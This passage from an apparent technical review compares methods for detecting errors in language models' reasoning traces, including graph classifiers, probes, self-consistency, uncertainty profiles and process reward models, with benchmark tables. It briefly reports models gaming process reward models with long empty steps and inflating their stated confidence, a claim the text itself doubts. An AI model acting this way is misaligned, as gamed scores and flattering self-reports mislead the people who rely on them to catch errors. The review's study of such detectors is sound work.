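According to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning units that the original layer already had. If so, some of CRV's signal might be available without training transcoders.

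### Drawing the argument as a tree

A much simpler approach ignores the model's internals and maps the reasoning as written. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, turn a long trace into a tree, in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, writes a short outline of the trace's main steps.
2. A program splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
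3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the outline.
4. It labels each thought as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
5. A program joins the thoughts into a tree.

Suppose a model sets up a problem (step 1), calculates (step 2) and states a result (step 3), and then writes "Wait" and redoes the calculation. The new calculation is another attempt at step 2, so the program attaches it to step 1 as a second branch. A trace without revisions forms a single line, while frequent revisions produce a tree with many branches.

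A *graph neural network* then predicts whether the final answer is right. In this classifier, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from five reasoning models, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Problems | Accuracy from length alone | Accuracy from the tree |
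|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 67% to 77% | 70% to 83% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61% to 70% | 67% to 74% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 76% to 85% | 78% to 86% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 55% to 64% | 71% to 76% |

The tree was a better predictor than length in every comparison, by 5.6 percentage points on average. It added almost nothing on programming problems, because length was already a good predictor there. The largest gains were on MMLU-Pro, but some of these may come from recognising the type of question. A classifier using similar trees distinguished mathematics problems from GPQA questions with 84% accuracy, and a classifier that can identify the subject can also learn in which subjects the model makes more errors.

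Jiang and colleagues looked at which parts of the tree drove predictions of failure and found both too many branches and too few. They counted these patterns in 100 wrong answers from three tasks, so the counts don't show how common the patterns are in right answers. They expect the signal to weaken as models learn to organise their reasoning better.

### Drawing it as a graph

A tree gives each node only one parent, so it can't show that "5 + 6 = 11" in the correct tennis-ball trace depends on both of the lines before it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents CoT2Graph, a method that allows any number of arrows into a step. In the wrong trace, "5 + 2 = 7" would have an arrow from the first line only, and the line that works out the 6 balls would have no arrow to a later step.

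Llama 3.1 8B draws the arrows between steps. For each pair, it labels whether the earlier step contributes to the later one, rates the strength of the contribution from 0 to 10, and classifies the earlier step's role as a premise, background, something to comment on, or something to plan or check. It also marks repeated steps, which a program merges into one node. The arrows therefore show what a reader would think a step depends on, which may differ from what the model that wrote the trace used.

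A graph neural network takes as input the positions of the steps and the arrows between them, but none of the text. The table shows how accurately it predicts whether the answer to a GPQA question is right.

| Model that wrote the trace | Length alone | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
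| MiMo-7B-RL (from Xiaomi) | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The improvement over the tree is about two points in each row. Results with the 7B model typically varied by two to three points between random splits of the data, each with 100 test traces, so the improvement over the tree is less certain than the improvement over length.

The MiMo result is weaker than it looks because the classifier's macro F1 was only 51.5%, compared with 62.0% for the 7B DeepSeek model. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a classifier can't do well by always predicting the more common outcome. When Banfi and colleagues trained on one model's traces and tested on another's, macro F1 ranged from 45.8% to 60.7%.

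As with CRV, simple descriptions of the graph are weak predictors of errors. A classifier that used only the graph's size, density and numbers of connections reached 60.5% on the 7B model's traces, below the 65.9% from length alone. A classifier that averaged the properties of nodes and arrows, without following any connections, reached 68.4%. Using the pattern of connections as well added about two points.

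The types of arrow mattered more. Replacing them all with a single type lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 66.1%. Banfi and colleagues argue that, without the text, any success must come from how the reasoning is organised. But Llama labelled the arrows by reading the text. If it is less likely to label a step a direct consequence when the logic is bad, the labels already contain information about correctness.

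### Planning, synthesis and the steps that go wrong

To see what the network relied on, Banfi and colleagues looked for a small set of nodes that was enough to preserve its prediction. When the network correctly predicted that a trace was right, these nodes were concentrated in the first 20% to 25% of the steps, where the model mostly defined the problem and planned its approach. When it correctly predicted that a trace was wrong, they were nearer the middle and were often steps with many incoming arrows that tried to combine several lines of reasoning.

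The researchers warn that these scores "explain the GNN predictor, not the LLM" (GNN stands for graph neural network), so the scores don't establish that good planning produces right answers or that overloaded steps produce wrong ones. The location of the important nodes also fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' finding that most errors begin early in the trace. An overloaded step in the middle may be an attempt to reconcile results that were already inconsistent.

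Guo and colleagues found that patterns in which two nodes point to a third were more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Their graphs connect tokens inside the model, so this finding doesn't directly conflict with the earlier results, but it doesn't support a general rule that reasoning fails where many paths merge.

Another reported pattern is probably mislabelled. Banfi and colleagues found that faulty steps were about 7% more likely to come before something they depended on, which they call skipping. But every arrow initially points from an earlier step to a later one, so a step can appear to precede its own premise only after the program merges repeated steps and creates a loop. They may therefore have measured a link between errors and repeating earlier steps.

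The graphs were much less useful for finding individual errors than for predicting the final answer. Banfi and colleagues trained a second network to classify single steps, using labels from GPT-5 Mini. It identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of "hallucinated" ones, meaning steps with a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. The gap may be partly due to the rarity of hallucinated steps, since a classifier can predict rare classes too seldom. But the researchers convincingly attribute it to the fact that redundancy is a relation between steps, while a miscalculation happens inside one. For example, the tennis-ball trace with the mistaken figure of 4 balls per can has the same arrows as the correct trace.

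## How does it compare with confidence, self-consistency and probes?

Other error scores are often simpler than attribution and take less compute. The strongest use agreement among several answers to the same question (self-consistency) or a classifier trained on the model's activations (a probe). No published study appears to have tested attribution shape and self-consistency on the same traces, so they can only be compared indirectly. The most important known weakness of these other scores is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

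### How the rival scores work

The simplest score is *log-probability*, usually the average of log *p* over the tokens of a trace, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. *Entropy* is computed over all possible next tokens and is high when many of them are about equally likely. *Self-certainty* measures how far the next-token probabilities are from being equal. These scores need only the token probabilities, not labels or extra text. They miss errors that a model makes confidently, and they can raise false alarms when a model is unsure only about wording.

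Another option is to ask the model about its answer. *Stated confidence* is a rating that the model writes, such as 4 out of 5. For *P(True)*, someone shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of "true" as the score. Neither needs labels, and stated confidence needs no access to the model's internals. But models tend to rate nearly all their answers highly. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave its highest rating to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for entropy and 0.805 for a probe on the same questions.

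*Self-consistency* samples several reasoning traces for one question and uses the share that reach the most common answer as a confidence score. If eight traces answer 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 7 and 13, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The method needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals, but it takes several times the computation of a single trace. It also needs answers that a program can compare, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. If the model makes the same error in most traces, the score stays high and the method misses the error.

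A *linear probe* uses the model's activations at one layer:

*P*(error) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

- *h* is the list of activations, often at the last token of the trace.
- *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned from traces that someone has marked right or wrong.
- σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

A probe takes at most one extra forward pass per trace, but it needs labels and access to the model's internals. It can miss kinds of error that were not in its training data.

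### Six scores on the same problems

Yuan and colleagues compared these methods on 200 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B. They also included CCS, a type of probe that needs no labels.

| Method | AUROC | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.953 | 1 forward pass |
| Self-consistency, 5 samples | 0.823 | 5 generations in all |
| P(True) | 0.721 | 1 question |
| CCS | 0.718 | 1 forward pass |
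| Log-probability | 0.676 | None |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | 1 question |

The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but conceal them. The results may show only that the activations contain information about correctness that the ratings do not.

The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest of the five models tested on separate problems. The other four scored between 0.724 and 0.852. Two larger models scored even higher, at 0.956 and 0.977, but those figures come from cross-validation on the same 100 problems used to choose the layer.

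The larger models also have suspiciously low accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B solved 33% of the problems, while the 7B version solved 62%. This may be because many of the 72B model's traces were cut off or ended with answers that the grading program could not recognise. A probe at the last token could easily detect such endings without detecting any bad reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids a similar problem by removing lines such as "Final Answer:" before it scores a trace.

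In a test on 89 traces, Yuan and colleagues also found that a probe scored 0.787 after only the first step (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840), compared with 0.800 for a probe on the whole trace. Most of the signal was therefore present before the model had done much reasoning. A classifier given the text of the first step scored 0.590, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result. The activations could still reflect how hard the question is for the model.

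### A good detector can be bad at choosing

Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 traces per problem and tested whether the probe, which ranks traces very well, could pick the best one.

| How to choose among 12 traces | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By lowest probe score | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| With perfect knowledge | 88% | 91% |

With the smaller model, the probe did far worse than a vote, and with the larger model it did worse than chance. As in Noël's test of choosing among 16 proofs, a high AUROC did not guarantee good choices, because AUROC mostly compares traces from different problems.

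Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in 9 of 10 traces and a hard problem right in 1 of 10. A detector gives every trace of the easy problem an error score of 0.1 and every trace of the hard one 0.9. The 10 wrong traces and 10 right ones form 100 wrong-right pairs. In 81 of them, the wrong trace comes from the hard problem and the right one from the easy problem, so the wrong trace correctly gets the higher score. In one pair, the right trace scores higher. The other 18 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but the detector can't tell a wrong trace from a right one on the same problem.

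Yuan and colleagues checked whether their probe was only recognising hard problems. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and looked at the problems with both right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B had 18 of these, and the probe's average score was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for right ones (Cohen's *d* = 0.55). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.953. For the 14B model *d* was only 0.13, and for a DeepSeek reasoning model the difference was reversed but not significant, with only 14 problems. The probe seems to detect something about individual traces, but much of its success probably comes from recognising hard problems.

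*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) calculates AUROC separately for each problem and averages the results. Self-certainty scored between 0.32 and 0.66 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so in some of them it tended to rate wrong traces above correct ones. The paper's own method cuts a trace short, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer stays the same. This method scored between 0.54 and 0.80. According to the paper, only this within-problem AUROC predicts whether weighting votes by confidence will beat a plain vote.

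This matters less if the aim is to decide which answers a person should check, because recognising hard problems is useful for that. But recognising hard problems isn't evidence that a detector has found anything wrong with the reasoning, so anyone who tests attribution shape should report both figures.

### Why did probes fail on single steps?

The linear probes that Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline scored only 0.53 to 0.56. Several differences between the two studies help explain these low scores, some more than others.

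Part of the gap is due to the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, on which Yuan and colleagues' whole-trace probe reached 0.811 rather than 0.953.

The rarity of errors probably explains less. It doesn't directly affect AUROC, but it leaves a probe with few errors to learn from. The linear probe scored 0.529 on Boolean logic, where very few steps were wrong, and only 0.559 on GSM8K, where errors were over 30 times as common. The choice of token doesn't seem to matter much either. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over each step, and a probe at the last token did slightly worse.

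The most important difference is probably that one study scored whole traces and the other scored steps. Hard problems tend to produce wrong traces, so a probe on whole traces can do well by detecting difficulty. Detecting difficulty helps much less with scoring steps, because even a trace that goes wrong usually has correct steps before its first mistake. Training both kinds of probe on the same traces would test this explanation, and the same test would work for attribution.

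### Error directions in attention heads

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, looked at what each attention head outputs, not at where it attends. They sampled right and wrong traces for the same problem, averaged a head's output over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This removes whatever the two groups share, such as the topic. Repeating it over many problems gave a set of differences, from which they extracted the few directions that varied most. A head's error score at one token is:

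*d* = ‖*B*(*a* − *μ*)‖²

- *a* is the head's output at that token.
- *μ* is the average output over all correct traces.
- *B* holds the error directions, so multiplying by it keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was concentrated in a few heads, which Li and colleagues marked for having an AUROC above 0.65. That AUROC is modest, and length may contribute to it, because a trace's score is its highest value at any token and a longer trace has more chances of a high value. The researchers removed differences between problems when they built the directions, but they measured AUROC across problems, so difficulty could also contribute.

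They then removed the error component whenever a head's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 47.8% to 53.0%, while the best rival method that also altered activations reached 50.6%. The confidence intervals for 47.8% and 53.0% overlap. The researchers also tried several settings on MATH-500 itself, and all but the best scored between 49.2% and 50.2%, so a setting chosen in advance could produce a smaller gain.

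### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Self-consistency assumes that wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The main comparison used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Switching extended reasoning on or off doesn't change the model's weights, so differences in training can't explain the results.

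Althoubi's measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is how many of them are *a*. If the wrong answers are 7, 7, 7, 12 and 13, then *C* = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons that held the model and benchmark fixed. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. The index also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes, so the rise is probably not just because the problems a model still gets wrong when it reasons are the ones with a tempting wrong answer.

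The experiment shows that reasoning concentrates errors, but not how. One plausible explanation is that the model makes the same early mistake in different samples and carries it forward, as in the wrong commitments that Chen and colleagues found in long traces. If so, another sample provides little independent evidence.

Agreement between samples can't reveal errors that a model makes every time. Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. A score based on how much the samples differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model answers correctly in 30% of traces and gives one particular wrong answer in 60%, a single trace is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over many traces is almost always wrong. Althoubi reports that in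 *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting reduced accuracy on 56.6% of graduate-level science problems for one small model and 65.7% for another.

Reasoning has a second effect that offsets the first. It cut the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, leaving fewer problems where scattered errors could have helped the vote. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

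Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in the vote. Across every model and benchmark, 280 combinations in all, none significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, because weighting seldom overturns a majority. If five samples give one answer and three give another, the average weight of the three must be more than 5/3 that of the five for their answer to win. Where the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi did not test filtering, where a detector removes suspect traces before the vote.

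Some confidence signals mainly reflected length. The number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors by Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part that length could explain. Length alone scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length also transferred worse than the other main signals for most of the models.

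A classifier that combined agreement with five other signals, including length and a probe, did no better than agreement alone on the four benchmarks it was not trained on. This is a discouraging precedent for adding attribution as another signal. In predicting correctness, the same classifier gave the log-probability of the answer a positive weight for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and a negative weight with reasoning. Althoubi takes this to mean that high confidence can predict errors in a reasoning model. But the weight on one signal also depends on the other five, so a negative weight doesn't prove that high log-probability predicts errors when used alone.

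### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

Averaging confidence over a whole trace hides when the model was uncertain. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) therefore describe how uncertainty changes along the trace, much as attribution shape describes where influence falls. They use five values: the average uncertainty early, midway and late in the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to the uncertainty, and how well that line fits. They calculate these for three measures of uncertainty, once for the next token and once for the final answer, which gives 30 numbers.

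A logistic regression on these numbers predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807 across five models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, so for some models it was close to guessing. Using only the first 300 tokens, the regression reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, but some solutions are hardly longer than that, which makes the result less impressive.

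Grünefeld and colleagues report an improvement over Zhao and colleagues' circuit-based method, 0.783 against 0.702 with the same Llama model. But they scored whole traces, while Zhao and colleagues scored single steps, so the figures do not show which method is better.

Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as they went on. It followed a straight line more closely in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but in wrong traces for the reasoning models, so a single rule based on linearity would favor wrong traces for some models.

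A model can become more certain while the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose a model starts the tennis-ball problem evenly split between 11, the right answer, and 7, then becomes 95% sure of 7. The entropy of its answer falls from 0.69 to 0.20, while the probability of the right answer falls from 50% to 5%. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, studied when falling entropy goes with progress towards the right answer. At several points in each trace, they estimated the entropy of the model's answer and the improbability of the correct one, and calculated the correlation between them. A correlation near 1 means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls.

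| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | −0.315 | −0.393 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction training | 0.755 | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before instruction training | 0.783 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after instruction training | 0.867 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled 7B | 0.795 | −0.775 |

The correlation usually rose with further training, probably because that training rewards correct answers. It was often weak or negative on harder problems, where people most need an error signal. The DeepSeek model had one of the strongest positive correlations on GSM8K but the most negative of all 16 models on MATH. Computing these correlations requires the right answer, so they can't serve as a detector, but they show that a threshold on falling entropy may work on easy problems and mislead on hard ones.

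### Asking for the answer twice

In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a test that takes little compute to check whether a trace supports its answer. They keep the finished reasoning, add the words "The final answer is", and have the model answer again. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of wrong ones. The second figure is surprisingly low, since a finished trace normally states its answer, and it would be worth checking how many of the wrong traces ended without a clear one.

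TrAC combines this check with the probability of the second answer and a profile of uncertainty over the trace. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns these signals into one score. Yu and colleagues compared TrAC with other methods on the same answers, using six models and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average AUROC | Time compared with one trace |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.672 | 1.00× |
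| Self-certainty | 0.678 | 1.00× |
| P(True) | 0.783 | about 1.00× |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.878 | 2.39× |
| TrAC | 0.894 | 1.02× |
| TrAC and self-consistency together | 0.916 | 2.41× |

TrAC slightly outperformed eight-sample self-consistency overall with much less computation, although self-consistency was marginally ahead on two of the five benchmarks. Unlike plain self-consistency, TrAC was trained on labels, but a trained version of self-consistency scored only 0.871, so labels alone don't explain the result. TrAC's performance barely changed when Yu and colleagues tested it on a benchmark or model absent from its training data.

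The gain from combining the two methods is especially relevant to attribution. All eight samples agreed for 7,485 answers, of which 243 were wrong. Agreement gives all 7,485 the same score, but the second answer still gave some information about which were wrong. Attribution could in principle do the same, because two traces with the same answer can have different shapes.

Most flags would still be false alarms. A detector that caught half of the 243 errors and flagged 10% of the correct answers would raise about 850 flags, and only one in seven would mark an actual error.

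### What could attribution add?

The closest methods combine attention with other signals, but they do not test attribution shape. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses attention to choose which earlier tokens count towards a confidence score. It scales down attention to the most recent tokens to correct for a bias. Last-step share might need the same correction. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) switches off some attention heads, measures how much the predictions change, and adjusts the score by how varied several sampled answers are. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) trains a probe on attention patterns, but for short factual answers.

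Earlier comparisons cover only part of the question. Noël compared spectral scores with log-probability on formal proofs, and Xu and colleagues compared StepFlow with voting, but StepFlow changes the answers instead of scoring them. A direct test would sample eight traces per problem, calculate attribution shape and agreement for each, and check whether shape still predicts errors among traces with the same agreement.

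The table sets out what each detector needs. The figures come from different models, problems and targets, so they do not rank the methods.

| Detector | Input | Labels | Extra cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Token probabilities | None | None | AUROC 0.672 over five mathematics benchmarks (Yu and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | None | One question | 0.674 on 200 mathematics problems (Yuan and colleagues) |
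| P(True) | Probability of "true" | None | One question | 0.783 over five mathematics benchmarks (Yu and colleagues) |
| Self-consistency | Final answers | None | Several more traces | 0.878 with eight samples (Yu and colleagues) |
| Linear probe | Activations | About 100 traces | One forward pass | 0.724 to 0.956 on 200 mathematics problems (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Error directions | Outputs of attention heads | Right and wrong traces of the same problems | Very little | Above 0.65 in a few heads (Li and colleagues) |
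| Uncertainty profile | Token probabilities and gradients | Marked traces | Up to two backward passes per token | 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K (Grünefeld and colleagues) |
| TrAC | Token probabilities and a second answer | Marked traces | One short answer | 0.894 over five mathematics benchmarks (Yu and colleagues) |
| Attribution graphs | Features inside the model | Thousands of steps | Up to about 4,100 backward passes per step | 0.925 on arithmetic steps, 0.702 on GSM8K steps (Zhao and colleagues) |
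| Last-step share | Attribution over steps | A few traces, to set a threshold | About 32 forward passes with ContextCite | Steeper slopes for wrong answers in three of five languages, but no AUROC (Ferrao and colleagues) |

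## How does it compare with process reward models?

A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. It needs only the text, so it can score any model's work. In mathematics, the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for attribution shape. Its main weakness is that it can miss errors in reasoning that reads well, and signals from inside the model that wrote the text might help catch them. No published study appears to have compared attribution over steps with a process reward model on the same traces.

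### Where the step labels come from

Human annotators produced the first large set of step labels, PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. They marked each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems as correct, incorrect or neutral.

Math-Shepherd, a slightly later method, replaces the annotators with repeated attempts. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Suppose a tennis-ball trace has reached "5 + 2 = 7" and the model continues it eight times. Six continuations answer 7, and two account for the unused cans and answer 11, which is correct. The label is 2/8 = 0.25, and the process reward model learns to predict 0.25 from the text so far. The procedure is almost the same as resampling, which measures a step's influence, but Math-Shepherd scores continuations by whether they reach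 the right answer.

These labels show whether the model can still succeed, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, had Llama-3-8B calculate 3*x*, then 2*y*, then their sum, for numbers up to 100,000. The first two steps were right 80% and 98% of the time, and the sum 42%. But only 6% to 7% of continuations from the first two steps succeeded, apparently because the test concentrated on numbers that the model could not add. When used to detect errors, Math-Shepherd's estimate flagged 86% of the correct steps as wrong.

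Their alternative is *information gain*, the change in the log probability of the right answer after each step. They train a second model to predict this answer from the text so far. If the answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or 1.10. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the gain is −1.79. On PRM800K, with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, information gain flagged 84% of the wrong steps and 37% of the right ones. The calculation requires the right answer, so it can't flag errors when that answer is unknown, but it could supply training labels.

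Four papers from 2026 make labels easier to obtain or more accurate. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* reports that labels based on a similar idea beat completion-based ones on all the problem sets it tested. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* generates labelled steps from planning problems. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a process reward model from final-answer labels alone, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains one on a language model's own judgements.

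### Finding the first wrong step

The standard test is *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions because three experts could not agree on them, so the most debatable cases are missing.

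A detector must identify the first wrong step in a solution or mark the solution as error-free. Its F1 score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step and *b* is the share of error-free solutions that it marks as error-free. A detector that marks every solution as error-free scores 0, because *a* is 0. (HalluZig's F1 combined different quantities.) On the GSM8K problems, Math-Shepherd has *a* = 32.4% and *b* = 91.7%, so its F1 is 47.9.

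The annotations also show that solutions with a right answer contain wrong steps more often on harder problems. The share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

Newer process reward models are often *generative*, which means that they write an analysis of a step before they judge it. R-PRM and GenPRM both work this way. So does the model that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, introduced in November 2026. They report these scores, averaged over the four problem sets:

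| Model | How it judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Scores each step | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, trained on PRM800K | Scores each step | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, 7B | Writes an analysis | 70.4 |
| GenPRM, 7B | Writes an analysis | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 4B | Writes an analysis | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | Writes an analysis | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt | Critiques the solution | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, with a prompt | Critiques the solution | 87.9 |

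The abstract of *GPRM* reports a 5.4-point lead over strong rivals, but that is its lead over R-PRM. It leads GenPRM by 1.5 points, using a model twice the size. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, beats all the specialised models by a wide margin, so a strong general model may be a better benchmark for attribution than any process reward model in the table.

GPRM also overlaps with attribution, because it gets some information about dependence between steps, though from the text alone. For each step, it checks whether the step is valid, fits the earlier steps and serves the question, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. Seeing the later steps reduced how often it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. Much of the improvement came from detours that looked like mistakes until later steps built on them. However, GPRM can't judge an unfinished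 trace until a model has completed it.

### Fluent errors and unfamiliar tasks

High scores on ProcessBench don't guarantee that a model checks the logic. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested one process reward model from Qwen and one from Skywork. Both rightly ignored changes of style, but the Qwen model failed to penalise reasoning paired with the wrong question. The Skywork model caught this but missed invented reasoning. The paper suggests that such models may mainly detect whether text reads like fluent reasoning. *EST-PRM* (2026) adds redundant steps, or empty phrases such as "clearly", to reasoning and finds that different process reward models have different weaknesses. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), models trained to maximise step scores can exploit the scoring by writing long but empty steps.

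Process reward models vary in how well they work outside mathematics. The larger GPRM, which had no training on agent tasks, found the first faulty step in 54% of AI agents' runs, against 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1. Most older process reward models were trained only on mathematics, and they lose much of their advantage on planning and general questions, as the comparison with probes below shows.

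### What the text can hide

A process reward model gives identical texts identical scores, regardless of how the models produced them. In the manatee problem, the number of glands equals the number of manatees. If a step shows only the numbers, a reader can't tell which quantity the model added, but attribution might show this. However, a reader can easily see that "5 + 6 = 12" is wrong, even though its attribution can look like that of a correct sum.

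Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, make the general case for looking inside the model. They prove that different attention patterns can produce exactly the same output from an attention layer, so a score based on text can't distinguish them. But this argument also works against using attention as a signal, because if two patterns give the same output, the difference between them had no effect on what the layer computed.

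Han and colleagues' own scorer uses both activations and attention, and learns from pairs of right and wrong traces for the same question. It ranked the right trace higher 78.6% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and 85.3% for Qwen3-4B. Shuffling the attention data lowered these figures to 62.5% and 75.7%, which they take as evidence that attention matters. However, part of the training taught the scorer to rate disturbed attention lower. Without that part, the scorer for the smaller model still reached 76.4%, and shuffling made almost no difference. Attention therefore seems to have added only about two points to the activations. The researchers did not compare the scorer with a process reward model as an error detector.

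### The nearest direct comparison

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) compared internal signals with process reward models on the same steps. They trained small probes on about 32,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. One used the model's activations, and another used token probabilities and each token's attention to the five before it.

The figures are PR-AUC scores. PR-AUC is roughly the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong, averaged over flagging thresholds. Random guessing would score about the share of all steps that are wrong, which differs between tasks, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

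| Detector | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 0.311 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Probe on attention and token probabilities | 0.461 | 0.618 |
| Probe on activations | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The best process reward model did slightly better than both probes in mathematics, but both probes did better in other domains, although they too had trained only on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the test labels and agreed with human annotators 90% to 95% of the time. The probes in the table learned from Qwen3-8B's own labels, so imitating DeepSeek-R1's judgements doesn't explain their success.

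The signals also complement each other. Adding the attention probe to a process reward model trained on PRM800K raised its PR-AUC from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on GSM8K. This is the best evidence so far that internal signals can reveal errors that a model reading only the text misses.

The advantage is less clear for long reasoning. With Qwen3-32B in its extended reasoning mode, the activation probe scored 0.631 in mathematics, well below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's 0.748. Outside mathematics, it scored only slightly higher than the reward model (0.558 against 0.532). Attention over five tokens rarely reaches beyond the current step, so *ReProbe* provides almost no evidence about how influence is spread over a trace. It also doesn't test attention without token probabilities.

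### Labels, cost, location and transfer

| | Process reward model | Attribution detector |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | About 250,000 to 860,000 traces with labelled steps, used once for all models | From a few marked traces to thousands of labelled steps, for each model |
| Running cost | A separate model, often with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, reads the trace; generative ones also write an analysis | From under half a forward pass with AT2, after costly training, to about 4,100 backward passes per step for attribution graphs |
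| Locating the error | One score per step | One score per trace for last-step share; one per step for attribution graphs |
| Transfer | Any model's text, but often weaker outside mathematics | New calibration for each model and often for each task |

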